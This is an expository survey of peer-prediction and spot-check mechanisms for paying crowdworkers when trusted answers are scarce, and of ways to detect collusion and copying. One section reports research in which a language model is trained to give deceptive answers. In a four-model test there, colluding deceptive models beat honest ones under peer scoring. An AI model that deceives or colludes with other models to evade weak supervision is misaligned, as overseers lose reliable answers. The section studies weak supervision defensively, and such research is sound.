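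The comparison is free only because the requester wanted five answers anyway. A firm that needs one answer per item has to buy a second for comparison. Bohren and Kravitz (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Costly State Verification, with an Application to Crowdsourcing*, study a firm that monitors workers by comparing their answers and cannot fine them. If the firm can commit to revealing other workers' answers truthfully, it does best to compare answers with an arbitrarily small probability. If it can hide them, it has to compare more often.

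All these figures depend on the other workers being careful. A pattern of behaviour is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can gain by departing from it alone, and a crowd of careful workers is one under this rule. A crowd that answers "yes" to everything is also an equilibrium, because anyone in it who reads an item and finds that the answer is "no" loses the bonus by saying so. Workers in the "yes" crowd earn 15.6 cents an answer without any effort, while careful workers have 7.8 cents left after the cost of their effort. A crowd of random guessers is an equilibrium too, because reading an item does not help anyone match a random guess. Liu and Chen acknowledge that their results do not solve this problem.

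### Subtracting the agreement that needs no reading

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, found a way to make blind agreement worthless. Their scheme relies on each worker answering many items. The requester awards a point when two workers match on an item, then subtracts the chance that they would have matched anyway, given how often each of them says "yes" elsewhere. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of "yes" among their answers to items that the other did not see, the score is

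(1 for a match, 0 otherwise) − (*f*₁*f*₂ + (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)).

Two workers who always say "yes" score 1 − 1 = 0. Two guessers match half the time and score 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. In the running example, if half the items are "yes", two careful workers score 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. At 15.6 cents a point, careful workers earn five cents an answer, which just covers their effort. The whole crowd costs $500.

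A mismatch earns a negative score, but the requester cannot fine anyone. The requester can instead add up each worker's 100 scores and pay nothing to workers whose total is below zero. About half of the workers who guess on their own would still end above zero by luck, so the rate has to rise to about 16.7 cents a point, which brings the crowd's pay to about $533.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium and that no worker earns more in any other equilibrium. This holds even when workers differ in ability and treat different items differently. However, workers earn the same in some other equilibria, such as one where everyone reads carefully and then reports the opposite, because they agree just as often.

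They also show that careful work is essentially the only equilibrium if there is some chance, however small, that one of the people answering each item is a trusted person who reports honestly and is right more than half the time. This holds even if the requester does not know who the trusted people are. A few trusted answers would therefore seem to be enough for a crowd of any size.

### Cheap signals

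Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, dispute that result's assumption that workers learn about an item only by working on it. Their main example is students grading one another's essays. A student can see an essay's length, formatting and number of grammatical mistakes at a glance. Workers can use low-effort signals like these to agree with one another. In a search job, the signal might be whether the query's words appear in the product's name, which would make an iPhone case a match for "iphone".

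Workers can match each other by using a low-effort signal that has nothing to do with the right answer. Suppose every worker in the running example says "yes" to even-numbered items and "no" to odd-numbered ones. Their answers always match, but each worker says "yes" only half the time, so the correction for chance subtracts only half a point. They score 0.5 per item, while careful workers score 0.32. The table shows workers' earnings minus the cost of their effort, at 15.6 cents per match or point.

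| What every worker does | How often two workers match | Left per answer, plain agreement | Left per answer, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 82% | 7.8 cents | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 100% | 15.6 cents | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 7.8 cents | 0 |
| Follows the item numbers | 100% | 15.6 cents | 7.8 cents |

Raising the pay per point does not help, because workers who follow the item numbers gain more from each extra cent than careful workers do.

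Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every scheme that uses only workers' reports, works for three or more workers, and does not require the requester to know in advance how honest answers are distributed. The proof swaps the roles of two signals. Suppose there are two patterns of information, A and B, that workers do best to report honestly if the others do, and A pays at least as well as B. In a job where careful reading produces pattern B and some low-effort signal produces pattern A, workers earn at least as much by reporting the low-effort signal. The requester cannot correct for this, because identical reports could come from another job in which careful reading produces A.

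The result is stronger when we account for workers' effort. If a signal that takes no work has exactly the same statistical pattern as careful answers, workers earn the same by reporting it, so they all prefer it.

The theorem shows that each scheme fails on some job, but not how common such jobs are. Dasgupta and Ghosh's guarantee still holds on a job with no low-effort signal. Gao and colleagues argue that a suitable signal is nearly always available, since workers could compute one from an item's description or name. Workers would still have to settle on the same signal, and someone working alone has no obvious reason to pick item numbers. Cues like essay length or a matching product name are a more realistic danger because people can arrive at them independently. In a 2014 experiment, however, participants did coordinate on uninformative answers.

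### Spot checks with and without peer scoring

If peer scoring cannot guarantee careful work by itself, the requester might combine it with a few expert checks. Gao and colleagues compare this hybrid with a simpler scheme. In both, the requester checks each answer with probability *p* and pays according to whether it matches the trusted answer. Unchecked answers earn a fixed amount *W* in the simpler scheme and a peer score in the hybrid. They prove that the hybrid needs more checks, even though it uses more information.

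Under the simpler scheme, let *Y* be a careful worker's average pay for a checked answer and *L* the most that someone can average there without effort. A careful worker expects *pY* + (1 − *p*)*W* − *c* an answer, and a lazy one expects *pL* + (1 − *p*)*W*. The fixed payment cancels out, so the lowest workable check rate is

*p* = *c* / (*Y* − *L*).

This is the effort condition again, which gives a rate of 12.5% with a $1 bonus. At or above that rate, careful work is the best choice whatever other workers do.

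Suppose the requester in the running example adds peer scores, corrected for chance, at 15.6 cents a point on the unchecked answers. If *p* is the check rate, workers who follow the item numbers expect 0.5*p* + 0.078(1 − *p*) dollars an answer, and careful workers expect 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*) − 0.05. Careful workers expect more only if *p* is at least 18.2%, so the requester needs 365 expert answers for $730 instead of 250 for $500. At $1 a point, the check rate would have to be about 40%.

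Peer scores pay workers for agreeing with other workers, even when those workers aren't reading the items. The expert's checks have to give workers a stronger incentive to read than peer scores give them to agree. When unchecked answers earn a fixed amount, workers gain nothing by agreeing, so each worker's decision to read doesn't depend on what the others do.

The general proof's one condition is that, if effort were free and the requester checked nothing, following the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium that pays at least as well as honesty. Gao and colleagues verified this for every general peer scheme they knew of, drawn from a dozen papers, assuming that the low-effort signal is spread evenly over the possible answers.

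The result also depends on Gao and colleagues' requirement that careful work be the best-paid equilibrium. If a requester only needs it to be one equilibrium among several, peer scoring at 15.6 cents a point is enough, with no checks. Gao and colleagues also count only the number of checks and treat payments as costless, which suits grades or points better than wages. They had used the simpler scheme themselves in a large class, with teaching assistants doing the checking, and report that it worked well over three years. The journal version, *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* (2019), keeps the conclusion but drops the phrase "Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse" from the title.

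### How many checks a peer score is worth

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use a check rate to express how well a peer score measures effort. The spot check equivalence of a scheme is the share of items that a requester with perfect ground truth would have to check to do as well. A value of 0 means the scheme is no better than paying at random, and a value of 1 means it is as good as knowing the answer to every item.

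Scoring methods can be compared in several ways. Requesters care about the total pay needed to keep everyone at a given level of effort. This is slow to compute, so Xu and colleagues use two substitutes. One is sensitivity, which is how much a worker's score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. The other is the correlation between workers' scores and the true quality of their work. They prove that, under certain conditions, methods that are equivalent by one measure are also equivalent by the other.

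They then simulated 50 workers and 500 items, each with four possible answers. Every worker answered 50 items, and every item got five answers. Workers chose an effort level *e* between 0 and 1, at a cost of *e*². At full effort they were right between 67% and 87% of the time, depending on the true answer, as in a real Mechanical Turk dataset. At zero effort they picked one of the four answers at random. The requester paid each worker in proportion to the number of other workers they outscored.

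When the goal was to hold every worker at an effort of 0.6, output agreement did better than spot-checking 60% of the items. Several schemes that correct for chance agreement were equivalent to spot-checking slightly under 50%. These schemes improved when each worker answered more items, because they need a good estimate of how two workers' answers are related. When the target effort was low, all the peer schemes matched only a low rate of spot-checking, because the answers of workers who barely try are a poor check on anyone else's.

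An equivalence of 60% would be worth $2,400 in expert fees in the running example. But the benchmark is weaker than the checking a sensible requester would do. Xu and colleagues give one point for a right answer on a checked item and zero for everything else, so a worker's score depends partly on how many of their items happen to be checked. In the running example, if everyone is careful, agreement with one random co-worker is as sensitive to effort as that benchmark is at a check rate of about 86%. If the requester instead checks the same number of answers from each worker, agreement is equivalent to a check rate of only about 39%, which would still be 780 expert answers.

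### The assumptions in dispute

Xu and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Gao and colleagues to three assumptions. One is that a worker's pay is the sum of separate payments for each item. Zhang and Schoenebeck (2023), in *High-Effort Crowds*, propose paying by rank instead. The requester ranks all the workers by score and pays a fixed amount for each place. Nobody's pay can be negative, so the scheme respects limited liability.

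Paying workers by rank avoids most of the money that separate payments waste on lucky answers. Suppose the requester in the running example ranks workers by how often they match a colleague and pays 10.1 cents for each person they beat. In a careful crowd, a worker beats half of the other 99 on average and earns $5. A lone guesser matches about 50 times out of 100 while the others match 82, so the guesser almost certainly comes last and earns nothing. The crowd costs $500, compared with $1,281 under ordinary output agreement. Even a worker who guesses only ten of the 100 items loses about $2.16 in pay to save 50 cents of effort.

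The prizes have to grow if the scores are noisy. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two workers competing for one prize. Each one's score is normally distributed around their effort, with a variance of 1 from the work itself and σ² from imperfect measurement. To keep both at effort ξ, the prize must be

4ξ × √(π(σ² + 1)),

or the two workers' combined cost of effort if that is larger. If σ² rises from 0 to 3, the prize doubles. More checking reduces σ², so the requester can spend money either on checks or on prizes.

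Rank-based pay still allows lazy equilibria. The total payment is $500 whatever the crowd does. If everyone guesses, the ranking by agreement is random, reading cannot improve anyone's place, and each worker expects $5 for no work. To let one careful person get ahead, the requester would have to rank workers by their results on spot checks. Steep prizes can also distort answers. Xu and colleagues note that workers in a winner-take-all contest may answer less honestly to make their scores more variable, since only the top score wins. Zhang and Schoenebeck add noise to the scores to counter this, but the noise may weaken the incentive to work. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for scores that keep honesty optimal under a wider range of payment rules. It also compares schemes by the budget each needs to produce a given effort, which depends on the payment rule as well as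 the score.

The next disputed assumption is that the payment for a checked answer is fixed. Xu and colleagues point out that a larger payment allows rarer checks, the same trade-off that Becker described for fines. But the simple scheme still needs fewer checks than the hybrid. With a $2.50 bonus, the simple scheme needs a 5% check rate, and the hybrid with 15.6-cent peer scores needs 7.6%.

The most important difference is the assumption about lazy workers. Gao and colleagues assume that they all see the same low-effort signal and agree perfectly, while in the simulation by Xu and colleagues they answer independently and at random. Random guessers have nothing to coordinate on, so the simulation could not have revealed the failure that Gao and colleagues describe. It also calculated pay for a crowd already working at the target effort, without checking whether the workers would all prefer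 some other equilibrium.

Xu and colleagues argue that Gao and colleagues' theorem assumes its own conclusion. The theorem requires the lazy equilibrium to pay best when effort is free, which amounts to giving peer prediction a spot check equivalence of zero. The complaint is only partly fair, because Gao and colleagues derived this condition for the schemes they examined from the existence of a shared signal that workers can get with little effort.

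Lazy workers can do as well as careful ones even if they don't always agree with each other. In the running example, suppose the requester pays a generous 30 cents a point for agreement corrected for chance. Careful workers net 4.6 cents an answer after subtracting the cost of their effort. Workers who follow an easy cue net the same amount if any two of them agree about 65% of the time.

Xu and colleagues concede that signals that take little effort to observe may still be a very strong objection, because many real jobs have them. For example, people who rate answers written by AI systems can judge whether an answer sounds authoritative much more easily than whether it is true, and labels based on how it sounds could encourage models to make things up. Xu and colleagues point to attempts to design around the problem, including a scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck that pays diligent workers for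 correctly predicting the easy signals that less diligent workers report. That scheme assumes that diligent workers can see those signals too.

A requester can rely on a high equivalence only if most of the crowd is already working and the items offer no easy cue.

### Passing trust down a hierarchy

Two other schemes start from expert checks on a few workers and use those workers to check the rest. de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2017), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*, begin with the problem of scale. If a supervisor checks workers directly, the number to check grows in proportion to the crowd. They propose a tree instead:

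1. The supervisor sits at the top, with a few workers directly below, more workers below them, and so on.
2. Each worker shares an item with the person directly above, without knowing which item it is.
3. The requester penalises a worker whose answer to the shared item differs from that person's.
4. The requester tells all workers which level they are on, but not who is above or below them.

Everyone in the tree does ordinary work, so nobody spends time reviewing. In the running example, the expert could check five workers, whose answers could be used to check 25 more, whose answers could in turn be used to check the remaining 70. If workers earn bonuses for matching, capped at $1, instead of paying penalties, each worker needs 16 shared items, since 16 × $1 × 0.32 just exceeds the $5 cost of careful work. If the top five all answer the same 16 items, the expert charges $32. The crowd earns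 about $1,320 in bonuses, so the job costs about $1,350, compared with $1,625 for checking 12.5% of the answers directly.

The argument for the tree runs from the top down. The top workers know that the expert checks them, so they are careful regardless of what anyone else does. Workers on the next level know this and expect an accurate standard, so they are careful too, and the same holds at each level below. de Alfaro and colleagues prove that every equilibrium then has everyone working at the required standard. If *f*(*e*) is the cost of keeping one's error rate down to *e*, ε is the highest error rate the requester accepts, and *k* is the number of items each worker does, the penalty has to be at least

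−*k* × *f*′(ε) / (1 − 2ε).

The term 1 − 2ε allows for mistakes by the person above. It is the same at every level, so the incentive does not weaken as the tree gets deeper. The result also holds for workers of varying ability, as long as they are proficient on average.

The tree can fail if workers don't know their level. Suppose everyone else in the running example always says "yes". A worker who doesn't know their level has a 5% chance of being checked against the expert and a 95% chance of being checked against someone who says "yes". Always saying "yes" matches the standard 97.5% of the time, while careful, honest answers match it about 52% of the time. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that a worker who knows nothing about their level can do best by joining such a crowd, and that telling workers their level is enough to prevent this.

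Telling them makes the scheme less fair, because the expert judges some workers and fallible colleagues judge the rest. With 16 shared items, a careful worker can expect $14.40 at the top of the tree and $13.12 lower down. The scheme also requires workers to believe that those above them are competent as well as motivated. If the top five misread the instructions about phone cases, the expert would mark them down, but workers on the next level would lose bonuses for following the instructions correctly.

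### Measuring workers through one another

Goel and Faltings (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Trust*, avoid the need for workers to know their level by measuring each worker's accuracy instead of just rewarding matches. Their mechanism works in rounds:

1. An expert answers a set of items, and the requester mixes these into the batches of a few workers, along with new items.
2. The requester estimates those workers' accuracy from the expert's items.
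3. The next workers receive batches that include some of the new items the first group answered.
4. From how often two workers match, and the known accuracy of one of them, the requester works out the accuracy of the other.
5. The requester pays each worker in proportion to α + β − 1, where α and β are the worker's accuracy on "yes" items and on "no" items.
6. Workers whose answers carry some information become standards for the next round, until every item has enough answers.

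For a worker who is equally accurate on both kinds of item, step 4 is simple. If the standard has accuracy *a*ⱼ and the two workers match with probability *m*, the new worker's accuracy is

*a*ᵢ = (*m* + *a*ⱼ − 1) / (2*a*ⱼ − 1).

A careful worker matches a 90% accurate colleague 82% of the time, and the formula gives (0.82 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.9. The same worker matches a 70% accurate colleague only 66% of the time, but the formula still gives 0.9. A worker's expected pay therefore doesn't depend on who the standard was. Goel and Faltings call the scheme fair in this sense and point out that the hierarchy is not. The formula works even when the standard is nearly always wrong. It fails only when the standard is right exactly half the time, and step 6 excludes such workers.

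In the running example, a rate of $6.25 gives a careful worker $5 for 100 answers and a guesser nothing on average. Goel and Faltings prove that careful, honest work then pays best whatever the other workers do, and that the rate does not have to rise as the chance of meeting the expert's items falls. In their simulation, 30 expert-answered items given to five workers were enough to calculate payments for 780 workers over four rounds. Average rewards were clearly positive for workers who reported honestly, zero for those who ignored the items, and negative for those who reported the opposite of what they saw. In a preliminary study on Mechanical Turk, workers spent more time and gave more accurate answers under the mechanism.

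The proof assumes that each pair of workers shares a very large number of items. With 30, the estimates are rough and get rougher with each round. For careful workers in the running example, the standard error is about 5 points after the first round. Any error in the standard's estimated accuracy then passes to the next worker in the opposite direction, so if the requester rates the standard five points too high, the next worker comes out five points too low. The standard error grows to about 10 points in the second round, 14 in the third and 16 in the fourth. These errors mostly cancel in an average over many workers, such as the one reported for the simulation, but each worker receives only their own estimate.

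The proof also assumes that workers treat all the items in a batch alike and make independent mistakes. Suppose the first five workers recognise the expert's items, read those carefully, and base their other answers on the item numbers. The requester rates them 90% accurate. A worker in the next round who also uses the item numbers matches their answers every time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 112.5%. A careful worker in the same round matches half the time, gets a rating of 50% and earns nothing. A rating above 100% should alert the requester, but an easy-to-follow signal that workers used less consistently would produce believable ratings. Mixing a few of the expert's items into later rounds would help if workers could not recognise them.

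Goel and Faltings also note that if everyone in the first round answers without reading, the requester has no informative answers to build on and must give gold items to the next workers too.

### Scoring AI models without a strong judge

Trusted answers are even scarcer when AI models may be more capable than anyone available to check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) apply peer prediction to this problem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Several models answer the same question, and a small "expert" model estimates how probable one model's answer is, before and after seeing another model's answer. The other model earns a higher score if its answer improves the estimate, even if the expert could not have answered the question itself.

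Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which cut its accuracy from 50.8% to between 34% and 43%, depending on the length of training. Further training on peer prediction scores raised its accuracy back to between 43% and 48%, although the expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. Direct grading by a model did worse than random guessing at spotting deception when the deceptive models were five to 20 times the size of the grader, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold. Peer prediction scores tracked accuracy closely in mathematics but hardly at all in the humanities.

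The theory covers a model that turns deceptive on its own, but not a group of models that do so together. In one test with four models, deceptive answers scored lower than honest ones when one model was deceptive, but higher when two or three were.

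## Collusion, copying and shared AI answers

Most of the methods so far work best when workers make their mistakes independently, which is less likely when they talk to one another or consult the same source. *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) defines collusion as sharing information or deciding jointly, against explicit or unspoken rules, in a way that gives the group an unfair advantage. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) cites two 2016 studies in which a large proportion of workers on platforms such as Mechanical Turk communicated and collaborated through online forums. Some of this communication is harmless, such as reviewing requesters.

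Whether trusted answers expose a group depends on what its members share. In the running example, with half the items "yes", the possibilities look like this:

| What the workers do | Right on gold items | Right on fresh spot checks | Two of them agree on an ordinary item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully and separately | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Agree on answers without reading | 50% | 50% | 100% |
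| Copy one careful worker | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Recognise the gold items and guess the rest | Close to 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Paste in the answers of one AI model that is 90% accurate | 90% | 90% | 100% |

Workers who agree on their answers without doing the task are the easiest colluders to catch. Their chance of passing *m* checks without a mistake is 0.5^*m*, which is 3% for five checks and 0.1% for ten. A more lenient pass mark lets more of them through, as it does with other guessers.

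If five colluders give the same answer to an item, the expert's $2 check provides one piece of evidence about the group rather than separate evidence about each worker. But a requester who suspects a particular group can pool its members' results on different items. Any one of 20 colluders has a 25% chance of getting two checks right. Together they have 40 checks, and the chance that they would get 30 or more right is only 0.1%. Twenty careful workers would have about a 0.15% chance of getting fewer than 30 right.

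Checking workers against trusted answers cannot detect copying, because it tests accuracy and not independence. Someone who copies a careful worker's answers passes exactly as often as that worker, however many answers the requester checks. Workers who submit AI answers raise the same problem without having to communicate.

Cooperating workers can also learn to recognise gold items that a requester reuses. Their gold scores then no longer show how accurate the rest of their work is, but fresh checks on ordinary items still do.

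### Five answers from one source

The requester in the running example buys five answers per item to cut the error rate from 10% to 0.9%. Copying removes that benefit quickly:

| Workers on each item who give the same careful worker's answer | Chance that the majority is wrong | Wrong labels in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None share | 0.9% | 17 |
| Two | 2.8% | 56 |
| Three, four or five | 10% | 200 |

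One copier among the five lowers the majority's accuracy as much as one guesser does, to that of a majority of three independent workers. If three of the five share a source, the other two answers never affect the result. Song and colleagues describe the smallest case, in which two of three workers collude and their label always wins the vote, even if they chose it at random.

Copying also pays well. Suppose five workers take the same batch of 100 items, one reads it and the other four copy the answers, and the requester pays $0.125 for each right answer. The group collects about $56 for $5 worth of effort. If all five had done the work, they would have earned the same amount for $25 worth of effort.

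KhudaBukhsh and colleagues point out that collusion leaves the requester with fewer independent ratings and can strongly bias the totals. Copying also makes raters seem to agree more than they do, so a requester who reads low disagreement as a sign of an easy task will be misled. The researchers' detection method, which uses no known answers, identified colluding groups with fairly high accuracy in synthetic and real data. Removing the effect of collusion brought the average rating and the spread between raters closer to their true values.

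### Why comparing workers rewards a group

Truth inference gives the most weight to workers who agree with the crowd, and colluders always agree with one another. Suppose 60 of the 100 workers answer by item number, as in the previous section, and three of them and two careful workers label each item. The first round of the Dawid–Skene method estimates that the colluders are 80% accurate and the careful workers 66%. The three colluders' votes then multiply the odds of their answer by 64, while the two careful votes can divide them by only about four. After a few more rounds, the method rates the colluders as perfect and the careful workers as no better than guessers, and half of the 2,000 labels are wrong.

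Scoring "yes" and "no" items separately neutralises workers who always say "yes", but not the colluders, who give both answers equally often. Ten gold items per worker would correct the ranking, as long as the colluders don't recognise them.

Paying workers for matching answers still rewards colluders when they are only part of the crowd. At 15.6 cents a match, a colluder earns 11.7 cents an answer for no effort, while a careful worker keeps about four cents after the cost of reading.

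Experiments with simulated colluders show the same weakness. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), researchers added artificial workers to real datasets until these supplied half of all the labels. The artificial workers all gave the same randomly chosen label for each item. Accuracy fell as their number grew, although a vote that corrected for uneven participation was more robust than a plain majority vote. The simulated colluders answered every item, which probably made them easier to discount than real ones, who would answer only some.

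If everyone colludes, the answers alone cannot reveal it, because a crowd of flawless workers would send in the same data. Dong and colleagues, who introduced the α-cost oracle, note that the platform then estimates that every worker is perfectly accurate. Unusually high agreement is one possible clue, since five independent workers who are each 90% accurate should be unanimous on only 59% of items. But this helps only if the requester already knows, from something other than the answers, that the items are hard enough for careful people to get 10% wrong.

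### The "Trick or Treat" experiment

Workers can settle on uninformative answers without talking to each other. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on Mechanical Turk to see which equilibrium people reach when a peer prediction rule determines their pay.

They presented the rule as a Halloween story. A group of children visits one of two equally likely types of house. One type gives out M&M's 20% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and the other gives out M&M's 70% of the time. Each child privately receives one candy, and a clown then asks everyone which kind they got and pays them according to how their claims compare. The clown cannot see the candy, and the instructions made clear that a child may claim either kind. The candy stands for what a worker learns by reading an item.

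Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing 20 or 30 rounds in fixed groups of three or four. They could see a summary of the others' earlier claims but could not send messages. Each player received $1 plus the average reward per round, which ranged from $0.10 to $1.50. About 2,000 people took part in the main experiment, each once. The researchers used a statistical model to infer each player's strategy from the sequence of claims.

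| Payment rule | Expected reward if all are honest | Reward for empty agreement | Games that ended in empty agreement | Games that ended with all honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, "M&M's" pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% on "M&M's" | About 5% |
| Three players, both candies pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | About 36% on "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Four players, full agreement is not an equilibrium | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for one, if exactly one differs | Under 5% | None |
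| Four players, full agreement pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% | None |

In the first version, the share of games in which everyone always claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. In the second version, neither candy paid more, which was meant to make coordination harder. Players settled on gummy bears, the slightly more common candy, and some said in the exit survey that they had done so deliberately.

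The two four-player rules discouraged empty agreement, but only 20% and 16% of players reported honestly throughout, and many of the others appeared to mix their answers. Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, although their pay didn't depend on it.

The design favoured collusion partly because people played repeatedly with the same partners and could learn to coordinate. This is harder when the requester matches workers at random on each item, and Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest testing random rematching. Besides being paid differently, members of the flat-pay group could not see anyone else's claims and had nobody to coordinate with.

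The experiment did not involve effort either. Honest players only had to report a candy they had already seen, and lying took more thought. In the running example, reading costs five cents an answer and flat pay gives workers no reason to do it, so the experiment's high honesty rate under flat pay would probably not carry over. Strangers who could not communicate still found a profitable empty answer within 20 rounds, and that finding does carry over.

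The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* cites the result as a case where peer prediction made things worse. Other evidence is more favourable. Gao, Mao and colleagues report that when John and colleagues surveyed psychologists about questionable research practices, those paid under a related truth-telling scheme admitted to more of them than a control group did. In their 2016 paper arguing for plain spot checks, Gao and colleagues call the experimental record mixed. They list three studies in which people reported truthfully and only one, the review's example, in which they colluded.

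### Fresh checks, rotation and limits on overlap

Fresh spot checks are the simplest defence against shared knowledge of gold items, because nobody can know the expert's answer to an ordinary item before the expert gives it. The requester can also compare the crowd's accuracy on gold items and fresh checks. If 20 of the 100 workers recognise the gold and guess everything else, accuracy is about 90% or more on gold but 82% on fresh checks. That gap is easy to see with 100 spot-checked items, or 500 comparisons. If only five workers do this, the gap shrinks to about two points and could easily be chance.

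The requester can also retire gold items before many people have seen them, but this makes gold more expensive. Each comparison costs about 11 cents for the worker's answer plus a share of the expert's $2. That comes to 21 cents with 20 workers per gold item, as in the running example, 31 cents with ten, and 51 cents with five. A spot check costs 40 cents, so a requester who needs to retire gold after fewer than about seven uses should buy spot checks instead.

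Limiting how many items any two workers share is meant to reduce copying. If workers choose their own batches, five friends can take the same one and decide all 100 labels with one person's work. If the requester assigns items at random, any two workers share only about four of their 100 items. Each member of a group of five then shares about 15 items with at least one other member, and only about one item in the whole job goes to three or more members. A group of 20 is still a problem, since about 106 items would go to three or more of them. The same arithmetic applies to one person who runs several accounts, which Song and colleagues list as a form of collusion alongside working together and plagiarism.

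Shuffling the item numbers and workers' identities separately for each worker stops a group from answering by item number. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) treats everyone giving the same label to every task as the only collusion still worth modelling after random assignment and shuffling. The correction for chance agreement already makes this strategy worthless. Shuffling does not hide cues in the items themselves, such as a product name that contains the search term.

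### Looking for pairs that agree too often

Copiers who share enough items give themselves away by agreeing. Two careful, independent workers agree on 20 items in a row about 2% of the time. Song and colleagues turn this into a statistical model, which estimates for each pair of workers the probability *H* that they collude on an item. If independent workers with the same accuracies would agree with probability *A*, the pair agrees with probability

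*H* + (1 − *H*) × *A*.

In the running example *A* is 0.82, so a pair that agrees on 91% of its shared items has an estimated *H* of 0.5, meaning they seem to have copied on about half of those items. Because the method estimates *H* for each pair, it allows for a worker who copies from different people on different items. Most workers don't collude, so the method also penalises every non-zero *H* to avoid treating a small excess of agreement as evidence of copying.

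Song and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, the method finds the true parameters as the data grow. The conditions matter because highly skilled workers also agree with one another. Two people working independently, each right 99% of the time, have a 67% chance of agreeing on all of 20 items. Telling them apart from copiers requires knowing how accurate they are, and without trusted answers the model has to estimate that from the same labels the copying may have distorted.

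Shared mistakes are stronger evidence of copying than shared right answers. In the running example, two independent careful workers are both wrong on an item 1% of the time, while a worker and their copy are both wrong 10% of the time. Each shared mistake that an expert confirms therefore multiplies the odds of copying by ten, whereas a shared right answer raises them by only 11%.

Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence of copying when a task has many possible wrong answers. *Incentivizing the Workers for Truth Discovery in Crowdsourcing with Copiers* (2019) models tasks with several wrong answers and assumes independent workers are equally likely to give each one. With four options, two careful, independent workers pick the same wrong one only a third of 1% of the time, and a shared mistake makes copying 30 times more likely.

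Assigning items at random makes copying harder, but also makes it harder to detect. Each pair of workers shares only about four items, which gives copiers little to copy. But two honest workers agree on all of them 45% of the time, so the requester has almost no chance of identifying copiers. In the running example, prevention is clearly the better choice, because with 4,950 pairs of workers, even a 2% false alarm rate would accuse about 100 innocent pairs.

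### A few trusted answers against a hostile crowd

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a small number of trusted answers can be enough even when most of the crowd is dishonest. In its setting, workers rate items and the requester wants to find the best ones, say the top half. A fraction α of the workers is reliable, which here means that their ratings roughly follow the requester's own and their errors are independent. The rest can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave.

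Reliable workers must roughly agree with each other, so they form one large group. If the share of reliable workers, α, is 20%, there can be at most five separate groups of that size. To choose among them, the requester can rate a few random items and keep the group whose ratings match best.

Suppose the running example has 20 careful workers and four groups of 20 colluders, each group following its own arbitrary pattern. Each item gets one answer from each group on average. If the expert answers 20 random items for $40, the careful group gets about 18 right and each colluding group gets about ten. The careful group scores highest about 99% of the time.

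Finding the groups is harder, because two workers rarely rate the same items. Steinhardt and colleagues put the ratings in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, then fill in the gaps with an algorithm that looks for a simple underlying structure. This works because the reliable workers' rows should be nearly the same once complete.

Collusion is also why the requester needs some trusted ratings if fewer than half of the workers are reliable. A group of colluders could rate items just as the honest workers do but with the items scrambled, giving item 7 the ratings that item 300 deserves. The two groups would then be equally consistent, and only an outside judgment could show which one was honest.

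Their theorem says that the work required of the requester and of each worker does not grow with the size of the crowd. The amounts are, up to constant factors,

log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²) ratings by the requester and 1/(βα³ε⁴) by each worker,

where β is the fraction of items to keep and ε is the tolerated loss in their average quality. With α = 0.2, β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the requester's share comes to about 900 ratings and each worker's to 2.5 million. A job with 2,000 items can't supply the second number. Steinhardt and colleagues say their bound for workers is probably not the best possible, and the figure they hope for would be about 800 each. The theorem establishes that dishonest majorities are not fatal in principle, but it doesn't provide a plan for a job this size.

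### Paying colluders to report one another

Another approach is to make colluders distrust each other. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) develops it for outsourced computing, where a client pays two cloud providers to run the same calculation and compares the results. This is cheaper than the usual comparison methods, which need three or more copies, but the providers can agree to return the same wrong result.

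Their solution builds up through three contracts:

1. Under the Prisoner's contract, both providers pay a deposit. A provider caught cheating loses it, and an honest partner receives it, minus some costs. Each provider then gains by secretly doing the work while the other cheats.
2. The providers can respond with a secret agreement of their own, the Colluder's contract. One pays the other a bribe, and both put down deposits that they lose if they break the agreement. If these deposits are large enough, betrayal stops paying.
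3. Under the Traitor's contract, the client offers immunity to one provider that goes along with the collusion but reports it, and a reward if the partner really does cheat. Reporting is then safe and more profitable than staying silent, so neither provider dares to propose colluding.

A trusted arbiter settles disputes by working out the right answer, and the provider at fault pays for it. Dong, Wang and colleagues prove that if both providers are rational, they will be honest and nobody will need the arbiter. The contracts run automatically on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and each cost less than a dollar to execute.

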